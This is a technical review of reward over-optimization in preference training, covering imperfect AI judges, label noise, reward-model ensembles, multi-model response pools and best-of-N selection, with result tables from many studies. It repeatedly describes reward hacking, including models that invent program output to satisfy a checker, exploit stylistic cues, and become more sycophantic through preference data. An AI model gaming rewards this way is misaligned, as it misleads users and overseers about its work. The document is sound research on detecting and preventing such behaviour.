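Checkers that systematically accepted wrong answers did lasting damage to accuracy. One accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly all the models' wrong answers, and accuracy stalled. Another accepted any response that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy again stalled below its normal level. It fell almost to zero with "python", because the models learned to write a program and then invent its output.

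The outcome depended on how often the models used the rewarded feature before training and on whether responses with that feature tended to be right. Features that were rare at first and tended to appear in wrong answers usually faded. A judge's bias may therefore do little harm if the model seldom produces what the judge overrates.

The checker's initial error rate was a poor guide to how training would turn out. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers the checker accepted, leaving only those above or only those below the right answer. The checker then made fewer mistakes at the start, but training ended with a worse result.

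### Three labellers and their scorers

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI labellers by tracing an over-optimization curve for each. They started from a 7-billion-parameter language model and generated two responses to each of 10,000 instructions. Three kinds of labeller then chose between the responses: crowdworkers, a pool of 13 simulated annotators, and a single GPT-4 prompt with no randomness. The pool combined three OpenAI models with varied prompts, and the researchers flipped a quarter of its choices at random to imitate human inconsistency.

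They trained a reward model on each set of labels and optimized against it with best-of-N, PPO and expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on best-of-N outputs.

| Source of labels | Source of scores | Did quality fall after a peak? |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers | Yes |
| Pool of 13, a quarter of verdicts flipped | The same pool, without flips | Yes |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | The same GPT-4 prompt | No |

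In the last row, GPT-4 did the scoring as well as the labelling, so the result does not show that its labels prevent over-optimization. Any worthless feature that GPT-4 rates highly counts as quality. The test can detect only the reward model's errors in predicting GPT-4, and a labeller with no randomness is easy to predict. In the second row, the flips affected the labels but not the scoring, so the damage was visible in the scores.

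Agreement rates would not have shown any of this. Before flipping, the pool agreed with the majority of three people on 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 66 per cent for another person and 68 per cent for the best single GPT-4 prompt. But the labellers differed in consistency. A single human verdict differed from the majority of three other human verdicts 35 per cent of the time, while a GPT-4 verdict differed from the majority of three other GPT-4 verdicts only 10 per cent of the time. Most of GPT-4's disagreement with people was therefore repeatable. When Dubois and colleagues compared majorities of four verdicts, one of their best GPT-4 annotators still differed from people on 33 per cent of pairs. That figure somewhat overstates the bias, because two panels of four people would not always agree.

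A further test isolated the effect of random flips. With 0 or 17.5 per cent of labels flipped, best-of-N quality kept improving as N grew. With 25 per cent flipped, it peaked and then fell, and higher rates made the fall worse. By the formula above, 10,000 labels with a quarter flipped are equivalent to about 2,500 clean ones. That is close to 2,000, the threshold below which Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance. The over-optimization in this test therefore looks like the kind caused by having too few labels, which more labels should postpone.

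The researchers also asked people to score some of the models trained on AI labels. The scores are win rates against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| PPO with human labels | 55% |
| PPO with GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| Before preference training | 44% |
| PPO with labels from the noisy pool | 43% |

PPO on the pool's labels raised the win rate from 36.7 to 46.8 per cent when the pool did the scoring, but people saw no improvement. GPT-4's labels produced a real gain, though a smaller one than human labels did.

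Some of the 5-point gap between human and GPT-4 labels may arise because the raters came from the same small group of crowdworkers that had labelled the training pairs. That group chose the longer response 62 per cent of the time and, where only one response contained a list, chose the one with the list 69 per cent of the time. Human errors are therefore partly systematic too, and a reward model trained on one group's labels will learn that group's biases. Each score also comes from a single point in training, so the table does not show when quality peaked in human ratings.

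The models in this experiment are long out of date, but researchers still use one model as both labeller and scorer. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a single reward model for both. To address concerns about this, it repeats one experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, again in both roles. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) likewise uses one simulator of human feedback to supply the training choices and compute the win rates.

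### Random flips and ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, added random noise to the labels in the gold-and-proxy design. Their 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They trained proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters on these labels, once unchanged and once with 25 per cent flipped.

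With the original labels, the researchers found over-optimization hard to observe under best-of-N, even at N = 12,500 (8.4 nats). With the flipped labels, the gold reward peaked and then fell within that range. More labels still led to higher gold rewards when the share of flipped labels was held at 25 per cent, as in Gao and colleagues' work on dataset size.

They then trained five copies of each proxy on identical data. The copies differed only in the order of the data and the random starting values of the output layer. The researchers combined the five rewards for a response in three ways:

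- Take the average.
- Take the lowest.
- Take the average and subtract a multiple of the variance.

Under best-of-N, the second and third methods showed no over-optimization with either the original labels or the set with a quarter flipped. Averaging alone still led to over-optimization with the flipped labels. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30 per cent with the original labels and 75 per cent with the flipped ones. Under PPO, the second and third methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered quality.

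Ensembles work because their members disagree about responses that the training data covers poorly. A judge's bias causes no such disagreement. If all five reward models have learned to add the same bonus c for a confident tone, the average and the lowest reward both rise by c and the variance stays the same, so none of the three methods removes the bonus. Coste and colleagues flipped labels without regard to the responses' content, so their results show only that ensembles protect against random errors.

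Later work has made this protection cheaper. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one reward model three output heads and reaches a gold reward similar to that of a full ensemble. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, need only one ordinary reward model. They describe each response by the vector e that feeds the model's output layer and estimate the uncertainty of its reward as

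b · √(eᵀM⁻¹e)

Here M is a sum built from the vectors of all the training responses, and b is a constant for a given dataset. The estimate is high for responses unlike the training data. Adding labelled pairs enlarges M, which lowers the estimate for responses like the new ones, even if their labels are wrong. If the judge is biased, a larger dataset can therefore lower the estimated uncertainty of a reward that is still wrong.

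Most research on noisy preference labels also studies random flips, which *ROPO* (2024) calls the standard assumption. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), flipping 40 per cent of the labels lowered DPO's preference accuracy from 63.6 to 55.2 per cent. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that each additional 10 points of noise lowered performance by less than 10 points when the noise rate was below 30 per cent, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40. The formula for random flips suggests a similar pattern, since it requires about six times as many labels at 30 per cent noise as with no noise, and a hundred times as many at 45.

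The same work found that three types of noise did similar harm at equal rates, and concluded that the rate matters rather than the type. Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic results show that this conclusion cannot hold for every type of error, since a checker with fewer initial mistakes did more damage when all its mistakes were in the same direction. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also notes that the errors of real model-based checkers are neither uniform nor independent.

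### The same pairs with human and AI labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI labels on the same pairs. They used PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, to relabel existing human preference datasets, which had 92,000 comparisons of summaries and more than 40,000 each for helpful and harmless dialogue. They trained one reward model on the human labels and one on the AI labels, used each for reinforcement learning, and had people score the results.

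| Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy, summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Reward model accuracy, helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Reward model accuracy, harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% |
| Win rate over the starting model, summaries | 73% | 71% |
| Win rate over the starting model, helpful dialogue | 64% | 63% |
| Responses rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

The reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate on all three tasks, meaning they agreed less often with human labels they had not seen. Yet people liked the resulting summaries and helpful responses about as much as those produced using human labels, and rated more of the harmless-dialogue responses as harmless. In direct comparisons of the summaries and helpful responses, neither kind of label had a significant advantage.

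These results are weak evidence about over-optimization, because Lee and colleagues chose which version of each trained model to evaluate. They picked four versions with high rewards, had a language model compare their responses with the starting model's, and read a dozen examples. This process would probably have rejected a version that had begun to deteriorate, so the results mostly compare how good each model was at its best, rather than when in training it reached that point. The researchers also removed stray full stops and spaces from the ends of summaries, which they suspected were a form of reward hacking and which appeared with both kinds of label.

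Both kinds of label also made summaries longer, from an average of 132 characters to 161 with human labels and 164 with AI labels. Adjusting for length lowered the win rates to 61 and 59 per cent respectively. For length, at least, AI labels introduced little bias beyond that of the human labels.

In one variant, the researchers skipped the reward model and had the judge, a small version of PaLM 2, grade each response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. This comes close to testing what unlimited labels would do, because the proxy was the judge itself, as it would be if a reward model had learned the judge's preferences perfectly. People preferred the resulting summaries 60 per cent of the time to those produced using a reward model trained on the same judge's labels. The judge agreed with people on only 62.7 per cent of pairs.

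This is evidence that following even a poor judge more closely can improve quality when optimization is limited, as the toy model predicted for small KL budgets. But the two cases also differed in other ways. The judge graded single responses in one and compared pairs in the other, and more than half of its pairwise verdicts depended on the order of the responses. The judge could also grade new kinds of responses as they appeared during training, whereas the reward model had learned only from the original pairs.

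Newer AI judges have not removed the need for human ratings. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a language model used some of a buyer's choices between product descriptions to predict the rest, with 61.6 per cent accuracy. The researchers considered this too low to replace human evaluation.

### Mixing human and AI labels

Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model on the human and AI summary labels together. The resulting language model beat the starting model in 71 per cent of comparisons, against 74 per cent for human labels alone. The difference was not significant, so adding a large number of AI labels brought no benefit but did no measurable harm.

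Xia and colleagues tested their correction, which uses human labels to measure and subtract the judge's bias, on three deliberately biased judges. One favoured the first response, one favoured longer summaries, and one favoured text it was likely to write itself. The judges agreed with the trusted labels on 63 to 67 per cent of pairs. With trusted labels for a fifth of the data, the correction gave better results than simple mixing. But the trusted labels all came from models. A sentiment classifier supplied them in one task, and Claude Haiku 5.5 stood in for human annotators in the other two. The experiment shows that the correction can recover one model's preferences from another's biased labels. People are less consistent than a model, so correcting towards their preferences may take more labels.

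Egashira and colleagues mixed feedback differently, replacing the faulty checker with a correct one at regular intervals. Using the correct checker on one step in ten largely repaired the runs that had stalled, but the runs that had collapsed required it on every second step. A small amount of trustworthy feedback may therefore be enough to correct a mild bias, but not one that rewards harmful behaviour.

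### The comparison that is missing

The experiments show that random labelling errors can make over-optimization start earlier, and that more labels or an ensemble can delay it. They also show that people can like a model trained on AI labels as much as one trained on the same number of human labels, at least when developers stop training early. They do not settle how the peak changes as the number of AI labels grows. Dubois and colleagues always used 10,000 pairs, and Lee and colleagues did not vary the number either. Coste and colleagues did vary it, but their only labelling errors were random flips, and the model that labelled the pairs also scored the results.

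A direct test would have people and an AI judge label the same pairs, in sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Researchers would train a reward model on each of the six sets of labels and optimize against it to five levels of KL divergence. People who had done none of the labelling would then rate the outputs. If the judge's errors mostly cancel out, ratings should peak higher and at a greater KL divergence as labels from either source are added. If they mostly do not, the peak for AI labels should level off, or even move to a lower KL divergence, while the peak for human labels keeps improving.

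The largest human-labelled set would cost about $130,000 and the largest AI-labelled set about $1,000 at the prices Banerjee and colleagues report. Rating each of the 30 resulting models 5,000 times would give each win rate a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Those ratings would cost about $45,000 at the price Dubois and colleagues paid, which was about 30 cents per rating.

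## Whether responses from many models help

Developers often collect responses from many models to keep a reward model from using one model's style to identify the better response. If one model wrote all the chosen responses and another wrote all the rejected ones, a reward model could fit the labels just by recognizing the first model's style. In a varied pool, each style should appear in both chosen and rejected responses.

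Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, a widely copied dataset, on this idea. For each of about 64,000 prompts, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, and GPT-4 rated the four responses. The pool included several sizes of the same model, such as Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so that one family's style would appear at different levels of quality. Later datasets follow the same approach. *COIG-P* (2025) uses 15 models because a single model can give monotonous outputs, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses 30 models from 12 families.

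### What a pool should change

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how strongly a writer's habits predict the label. Suppose the model that writes every chosen response uses bold text with probability p, and the model that writes every rejected response uses it with a lower probability q. A classifier that looks only for bold text, and guesses when it can't tell the responses apart, is right with probability

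p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + ½(p − q)

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, bold text alone identifies the chosen response 75 per cent of the time. The formula does not include the number of pairs, so adding more pairs from the same two models does not change this rate.

When responses come from a pool of models, the average of p − q over all pairs replaces the fixed gap, and positive and negative gaps can cancel. But they have to cancel within each kind of prompt. If the chosen responses use more bold text than the rejected ones in coding and less in mathematics, the average gap may be zero while bold text still predicts the label in each subject. The gap also remains if stronger models share a habit, such as writing longer answers.

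If a single model writes both responses, p and q start out equal, and only the judge's preferences can make them differ. By the formula, then, a pool of models is better than a fixed pair, but not better than one model that writes both responses.

There is some evidence that responses from a pool of models help reward models. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model only on UltraFeedback. It agreed with human labels 66.8 per cent of the time on average across four datasets, compared with 60.1 per cent for the best earlier open model tested on all four. The two models also differed in their training prompts, labels and starting models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the pool.

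*Divergent Paths* (2026) comes closer to testing this, with a reward model that predicts whether an AI agent's attempt at a task will succeed. When the training data came from two models instead of one, the reward model's score on attempts by a model absent from that data rose from 0.795 to 0.835. Its score for models it had seen was about 0.86. The second model added no new tasks, though it may have added more attempts. In image captioning, *Painting with Words* (2025) likewise found that responses from two sources worked better than responses from either alone.

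A reward model that makes better predictions does not necessarily train a better policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models with a different base model or different training prompts from the policy could do well on a benchmark and in best-of-N sampling but lag in PPO.

### The "More is Less" experiment

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on safety. They first fine-tuned six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then built seven preference datasets from the same 10,000 safety-related prompts and trained each model on each dataset with DPO for three epochs.

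Three of the seven datasets labelled responses by source. The trained model's own response was always rejected, and the chosen response came from GPT-4o, a larger open model, or the original dataset, where people had preferred it to another response. In another three, a reward model selected the best and worst of several responses. These came from the trained model alone, a pool of the six small models, or a pool of eleven that added GPT-4o and four larger models. The seventh dataset kept the original human-labelled pairs.

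To measure safety, the researchers gave each trained model 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a 5 counted as a failure. The table shows the percentage of failures.

| Training pairs | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.1 | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own responses, ranked | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 |
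| Pool of 6, ranked | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 |
| Pool of 11, ranked | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 |
| Larger model over own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| GPT-4o over own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 |
| Human-chosen over own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 |

Every model was safest when it trained on its own ranked responses. A repeat with 10,000 prompts from another safety dataset gave similar results.

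The choice of dataset hardly changed general ability. For this test, the researchers trained separate models on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and averaged their scores on five benchmarks. For each starting model, the averages differed by at most two percentage points between datasets. Scores on individual benchmarks sometimes differed more. Mistral 7B v0.3 scored 37 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after training to prefer GPT-4o's responses to its own, and 43 per cent after training on its own ranked responses. The version trained to prefer GPT-4o's responses offset this gap with a higher score on a test of truthfulness.

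### How easily separated pairs could mislead training

Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to how easily a model can tell chosen responses from rejected ones. They trained a linear classifier to separate the two. When GPT-4o had written the chosen responses, the classifier scored nearly all of them close to 1 and nearly all the rejected ones close to 0. When both responses came from the trained model, the scores overlapped.

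The DPO loss on the GPT-4o pairs also fell almost to zero within the first few training steps, while the loss on the self-generated pairs fell slowly. The researchers take the rapid fall and the poor safety results together as a sign of reward hacking. They think the model lowers its loss by learning stylistic differences, without having to learn what makes a response safe.

DPO's loss makes this plausible. At the start of training, the implicit reward is zero for every response, so all pairs have equal weight and the first step follows the average difference between chosen and rejected responses. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), summarizing work by Moya and colleagues, notes that this step already picks up any average difference in style. As in reward-model training, a pair's weight shrinks as the chosen response's reward rises relative to the rejected one's, so once style alone has created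 a large gap, the model learns little about content from that pair.

Across the six models and seven datasets, failure rates were lowest where the classifier had moderate success. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that pairs that are very hard to separate may differ too little in safety or have contradictory labels. But this is only a correlation. The datasets also differed in who wrote the responses and how labels were assigned, either of which could have affected both separability and safety.

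The researchers then tried to find the features responsible, using pairs that set human-chosen responses against the model's own. Training on these pairs gave a failure rate of 51 per cent. They changed one feature at a time and trained again:

- Matching the average length of chosen and rejected responses gave 49 per cent.
- Removing formatting such as list symbols, speaker labels and leftover input markers gave 60 per cent.
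- Keeping only pairs in which GPT-4 rated both responses equally relevant to the prompt gave 53 per cent.

With 100 requests, the standard error of each rate is about 5 points, so none of these changes is clearly different from zero. Length, format or relevance alone therefore does not explain the failures. But the controls do not rule out style in general, because removing one clue leaves the others. The researchers did not report whether the classifier could still separate the pairs after a clue was removed.

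Curci and colleagues show that small formatting differences, taken together, can distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. They described answers to school mathematics questions by eleven formatting features, excluding length. A classifier using these features ranked a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one 83 per cent of the time for one pair of OLMo 2 models, and every time for another pair of models.

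### Many sources or fixed labels

The results in *More is Less* point mainly to labelling by source as the problem, although the title suggests that the problem is using more models. Averaged over the six models, the failure rate was 14 per cent with self-generated pairs, 28 per cent with the pool of six and 22 per cent with the pool of eleven. It was 54 to 57 per cent in the three datasets where the source determined the label.

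The pool of eleven did better than the smaller pool for four of the six models, which suggests that variety itself did not do the harm. For Qwen2 and both Mistral models, it came within three points of self-generated data. On a cruder safety test, which only checks for stock refusal phrases, it matched self-generated data for Llama 3.1 and beat it for the other five models. That test misses refusals in unusual wording, so GPT-4o's ratings are probably the better guide, but the small gap between the pool of eleven and self-generated data depends on which measure is used.

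Wang, Chen and colleagues describe a version of the GPT-4o and larger-model datasets in which a reward model assigns the labels, instead of basing them on which model wrote each response. Results for this version would have separated the two explanations, but the full table of safety results does not include them. The table also omits the failure rates before DPO, so readers cannot tell whether the worst datasets made the models less safe, as over-optimization would require, or only failed to make them safer. Every dataset used the same 10,000 prompts, so the experiment compares sources of responses and does not test how many pairs a developer should collect.

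A short calculation shows why labelling by source is risky. Suppose model C writes every chosen response and model R every rejected one, and let C(y) and R(y) be the probabilities with which they produce response y. Given one response from each model, the chance that y₁ is the chosen one is

C(y₁)R(y₂) / [C(y₁)R(y₂) + C(y₂)R(y₁)]

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward r(y) = log(C(y)/R(y)). A reward model trained on these labels therefore learns to favor responses that are more typical of C than of R, and more pairs make it learn this preference more exactly. Quality affects the reward only to the extent that the two models differ in it.

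In the worst "More is Less" datasets, R is the model being trained, π₀. Putting the reward into DPO's exact solution gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · (C(y)/π₀(y))^(1/β)

With β = 1, the trained model would imitate C. Wang, Chen and colleagues used β = 0.1, which raises the ratio to the tenth power. Suppose GPT-4o uses a phrase in 20 per cent of responses and the model being trained uses it in 10 per cent, and the phrase is independent of everything else in the response. Under the exact solution, the model would use the phrase in 99.7 per cent of responses. Real training stops well short of this limit but moves in the same direction.

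In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) report a similar exaggeration. They used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer responses with three bold section headings over responses with two. The model went from writing 5.9 of these headings per response to writing 81.1. When both responses in each training pair had three headings, the number barely changed.

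Labelling by source could also harm safety more directly, because when the trained model refuses a harmful request, its refusal still becomes the rejected response. All six models had learned from safety examples before DPO, so this may have happened often, but Wang, Chen and colleagues did not measure it.

### The same responses with different labels

In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) tested how the labels affect general chat. They took one response from Gemma 2 9B and one from Mistral 7B for each of 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. In one dataset a reward model chose the winner, and in the other Gemma's response always won. They also built datasets that paired the best and worst of five responses from a single model. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval after DPO, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

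| Source of responses | Source of labels | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | None | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| The model being trained | Reward model | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Gemma only | Reward model | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Mistral only | Reward model | 15.5% | 19.4% |
| Gemma and Mistral | Reward model | 14.1% | 20.0% |
| Gemma and Mistral | Gemma always wins | 13.3% | 10.3% |

The reward model preferred Gemma's response about 70 per cent of the time, so always labelling Gemma's response as the winner changed roughly three labels in ten. For Llama 3.2, this change halved the win rate and left the model worse than it was before training. The effect on Llama 2 was small. Gemma also used more emojis than Mistral, and models trained on the labels that always favoured Gemma picked up habits like this.

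Using two sources made less difference when a reward model supplied the labels. The mixed data did slightly worse than either single source for Llama 2 and fell between them for Llama 3.2. The comparison slightly favours the single-source data, because those pairs came from five candidates per prompt instead of two.

Llama 2 gained far more from its own responses than from other models' responses, even when a single other model had written both responses in a pair. Part of the advantage of self-generated data in "More is Less" may therefore come from training on text the model would produce. Llama 3.2, however, did slightly better with Gemma's responses than with its own. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that on-policy responses help mostly on tasks with right and wrong answers and matter little on open-ended ones, which does not fit the Llama 2 result.

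### Traits that pass through neutral pairs

Labelling pairs by which model wrote each response can also transmit a fault that is not visible in any single pair. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, the rate was 12 per cent before DPO and 35 per cent after DPO on pairs in which Qwen3 32B's response was always preferred to Qwen3 0.6B's. When the researchers reversed the labels, the rate after DPO was 0.6 per cent.

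The larger Qwen model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one by this measure. In 15 further training runs with different pairs of models, the log of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy explained 76 per cent of the variance in the trained model's sycophancy rate. One would expect this relationship from the reward log(C(y)/R(y)).

The OLMo 3 preference data contained almost no conversations in which a user corrected a fact, and the chosen responses in those few were not sycophantic. The researchers also could not trace the effect to a small group of bad pairs. Removing up to 60,000 of about 260,000 pairs, selected by a method that had worked for other behaviours, made little difference. Filtering individual pairs is therefore a poor defence against this kind of bias.

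Half of the OLMo 3 data came from a pool of 23 models with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Training on only this data raised sycophancy less than half as much as training on the full dataset. In another training pipeline, Tülu 3, sycophancy fell slightly after DPO on pairs from a judged pool, but more than doubled when Blank and colleagues replaced the responses with ones from the two Qwen models. A judged pool weakened the bias in both cases but did not remove it from OLMo 3, possibly because more capable models tend to be both more sycophantic and more likely to win the judge's comparisons.

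### When a fixed pair is enough

Researchers disagree about whether a pool of models is necessary to do well on tests of ability. Geng and colleagues used 271,000 prompts from Tülu 3, whose preference data came from a pool of strong models with GPT-4o as the judge. They replaced every chosen response with one from Qwen2.5 3B and every rejected response with one from Qwen2.5 1.5B. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new pairs averaged 63.4 on eleven benchmarks, compared with 63.0 when trained on the original data and 57.2 before DPO. Relabelling the new pairs with GPT-4o gave 62.9, so in this case using a judge was no better than always choosing the larger model's response.

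Curci and colleagues found the opposite. They trained six models on two datasets with the same prompts. One was an existing dataset of judged responses from a pool of models, and the other always preferred Qwen3 4B's response to Qwen3 0.6B's. All six models averaged higher on seven benchmarks with the pool than with the fixed pair, and three scored lower after training on the fixed pair than before. They then tried four more fixed pairs and two larger sets of source models on four of the six models. The table shows the change in average score, in percentage points.

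| Trained model | Fixed pair, average of five | Seven sources, no judge | Nine sources, no judge | Original judged pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

The set of seven used the same models as the fixed pairs, with the larger models' responses always labeled as chosen, so it is the cleaner test of mixing sources. It helped three of the four models, but only by a few tenths of a point. The set of nine shared three models with the set of seven, and the researchers ranked all nine by benchmark scores. Responses from mid-ranked models could win or lose depending on their opponent, which weakens the link between one model's style and the label. The judged pool did best throughout, but it differed from the other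 datasets in both its labels and its sources, so variety alone cannot explain its lead.

The results conflict most for OLMo 2. On the 7-billion-parameter version, Geng and colleagues' fixed pair raised the average by 5.0 points and the original judged data raised it by 4.8. On the 1-billion-parameter version, Curci and colleagues' fixed pairs lowered it by 0.1 points on average, while the judged data raised it by 4.8. The two experiments used different source models, benchmarks and training settings, and no one has shown which of these differences matters.

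A varied pool can also fail because its responses are too similar in quality. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that updating a judged pool with a better judge and newer models brought no gain over the older dataset and sometimes did harm. The developers suspect that most of the new models were so capable that chosen and rejected responses hardly differed. Geng and colleagues also found that models learned more from pairs with a larger gap in quality, up to about half a point on a five-point scale. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared parts of UltraFeedback written by stronger and weaker models, and its results suggest that GPT-4's labels mattered more than the strength of the models that wrote the responses.

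A large pool of models also does not guarantee that style stops predicting the label. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined human preferences between descriptions of the emotions in a video, with each pair written by two different models from a pool of seven. A simple classifier could identify which model wrote a description from its text 99.5 per cent of the time, and the models' win rates ranged from 32 to 79 per cent.

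A predictor given only the names of the two models that wrote each pair scored 65.5 on a measure of agreement with human choices. A judge with 7 billion parameters, trained on these preferences and given the video, scored 66.8. When people preferred the description from the model that usually lost, trained judges still chose the usual winner's description 63 to 80 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues recommend balancing the data so that, for any two models, each wins equally often. This removes the average difference in style between chosen and rejected responses for each pair of models, whereas drawing responses from more models may not.

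## Whether drawing more candidates per prompt helps

Developers can also enlarge the pool of responses without adding source models, by drawing more responses to each prompt from the model they are training. A judge scores these candidates, and the developers pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. They usually draw only a few. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes drawing four per prompt for a Japanese language model and discarding pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. However, sampling takes little enough compute that developers could draw hundreds of responses per prompt.

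### Selection before training begins

Optimization against the judge starts while the developers are still building the dataset, because choosing the highest-scoring of N candidates is best-of-N sampling with the judge's score as the proxy reward. The formula for best-of-N's KL divergence puts the chosen responses 1.2 nats away from the model that generated them at N = 8, and 5.0 nats away at N = 400. Choosing the lowest-scoring candidate moves the rejected responses equally far in the opposite direction.

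Suppose a judge's score is a response's quality plus an error, and the two are independent standard normal variables. Given two random responses, the judge picks the better one 75 per cent of the time. With 8 candidates, the highest-scoring response (the chosen one) is better than the lowest-scoring response (the rejected one) about 96 per cent of the time, and with 400 it almost always is. But on average, half of the chosen response's lead in score over the rejected one is error. The judge overrates the chosen response by an average of 1.0 with 8 candidates and 2.1 with 400, and underrates the rejected response by the same amounts.

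Training tends to average these errors out if they are random. But if they come from a preference for a confident tone, the chosen responses will consistently sound more confident than the rejected ones, by as wide a gap as the one in quality. Drawing more candidates therefore makes the labels more accurate but also exaggerates artefacts such as this difference in tone.

In this example the chosen responses still improve as N grows, but with a worse proxy they may not. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that in Dubois and colleagues' experiment with a quarter of the labels flipped, best-of-N output got worse beyond N = 16. A developer who used such a proxy to choose from 400 candidates per prompt would end up with worse chosen responses than if they had drawn 16.

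### The early case for extreme pairs

In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) used best-against-worst pairs to improve reward models. They trained a preference model on half of a human-labelled dataset and used it to find the best and worst of 64 responses to each prompt in the other half. They then trained a new reward model on an equal mixture of human and synthetic pairs. The table shows results for summaries. The last column gives the win rate of each reward model's pick from 64 candidates against an ordinary response from the starting model.

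| Training data | Accuracy on human labels | Win rate, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human pairs | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus pairs of two random responses | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best response against a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best response against the worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Adding synthetic pairs of two random responses did not help, even though the same preference model labelled them, so the improvement came from selecting extreme pairs. The improvement grew with the number of candidates per prompt, up to 64. Adding the extreme pairs helped about as much as adding the other half of the human labels would have, or more.

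Pace and colleagues also proved that, as N grows, the label on the extreme pair is right with probability at least 1 − 2ε, where ε is the most the preference model can be off when it estimates the chance that one response beats another. The proof starts from a pair in which one response is certain to be better. The model gives that response at least a 1 − ε chance of winning, and its estimate for the extreme pair is at least as high. That estimate can be too high by at most ε, so the true probability is at least 1 − 2ε.

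The guarantee holds only if the error is small on every possible pair, including pairs with the unusual responses found by searching through many candidates. Pace and colleagues warned that sampling with a large N could exploit the preference model's errors on such responses, but they saw no downturn up to N = 64.

That result is somewhat credible because they graded the output with both GPT-4 and a separate model trained on held-out human preferences. Grading with the separate model would not reveal any bias that the human labellers had in both parts of the data. The test also involved little selection, since 64 candidates amount to only 3.2 nats.

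### What happened with hundreds of candidates

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) used extreme pairs to train language models directly with DPO. They started from two versions each of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and drew 5 to 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, or up to 400 for one model. They scored the responses with a reward model, ArmoRM. Each dataset had one pair per prompt, so drawing more responses changed which ones the pairs contained but not the number of pairs.

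Drawing more candidates did not reliably help any of the four models. One model's performance fluctuated, two declined, and the fourth improved slightly before declining. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3 8B Instruct, which declined most clearly.

| Candidates per prompt | Selection of each response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | None | 23.8% |
| 2 | 0.2 nats | 31.9% |
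| 5 | 0.8 nats | 45.2% |
| 20 | 2.0 nats | 46.9% |
| 60 | 3.1 nats | 43.0% |
| 200 | 4.3 nats | 43.1% |
| 400 | 5.0 nats | 42.0% |

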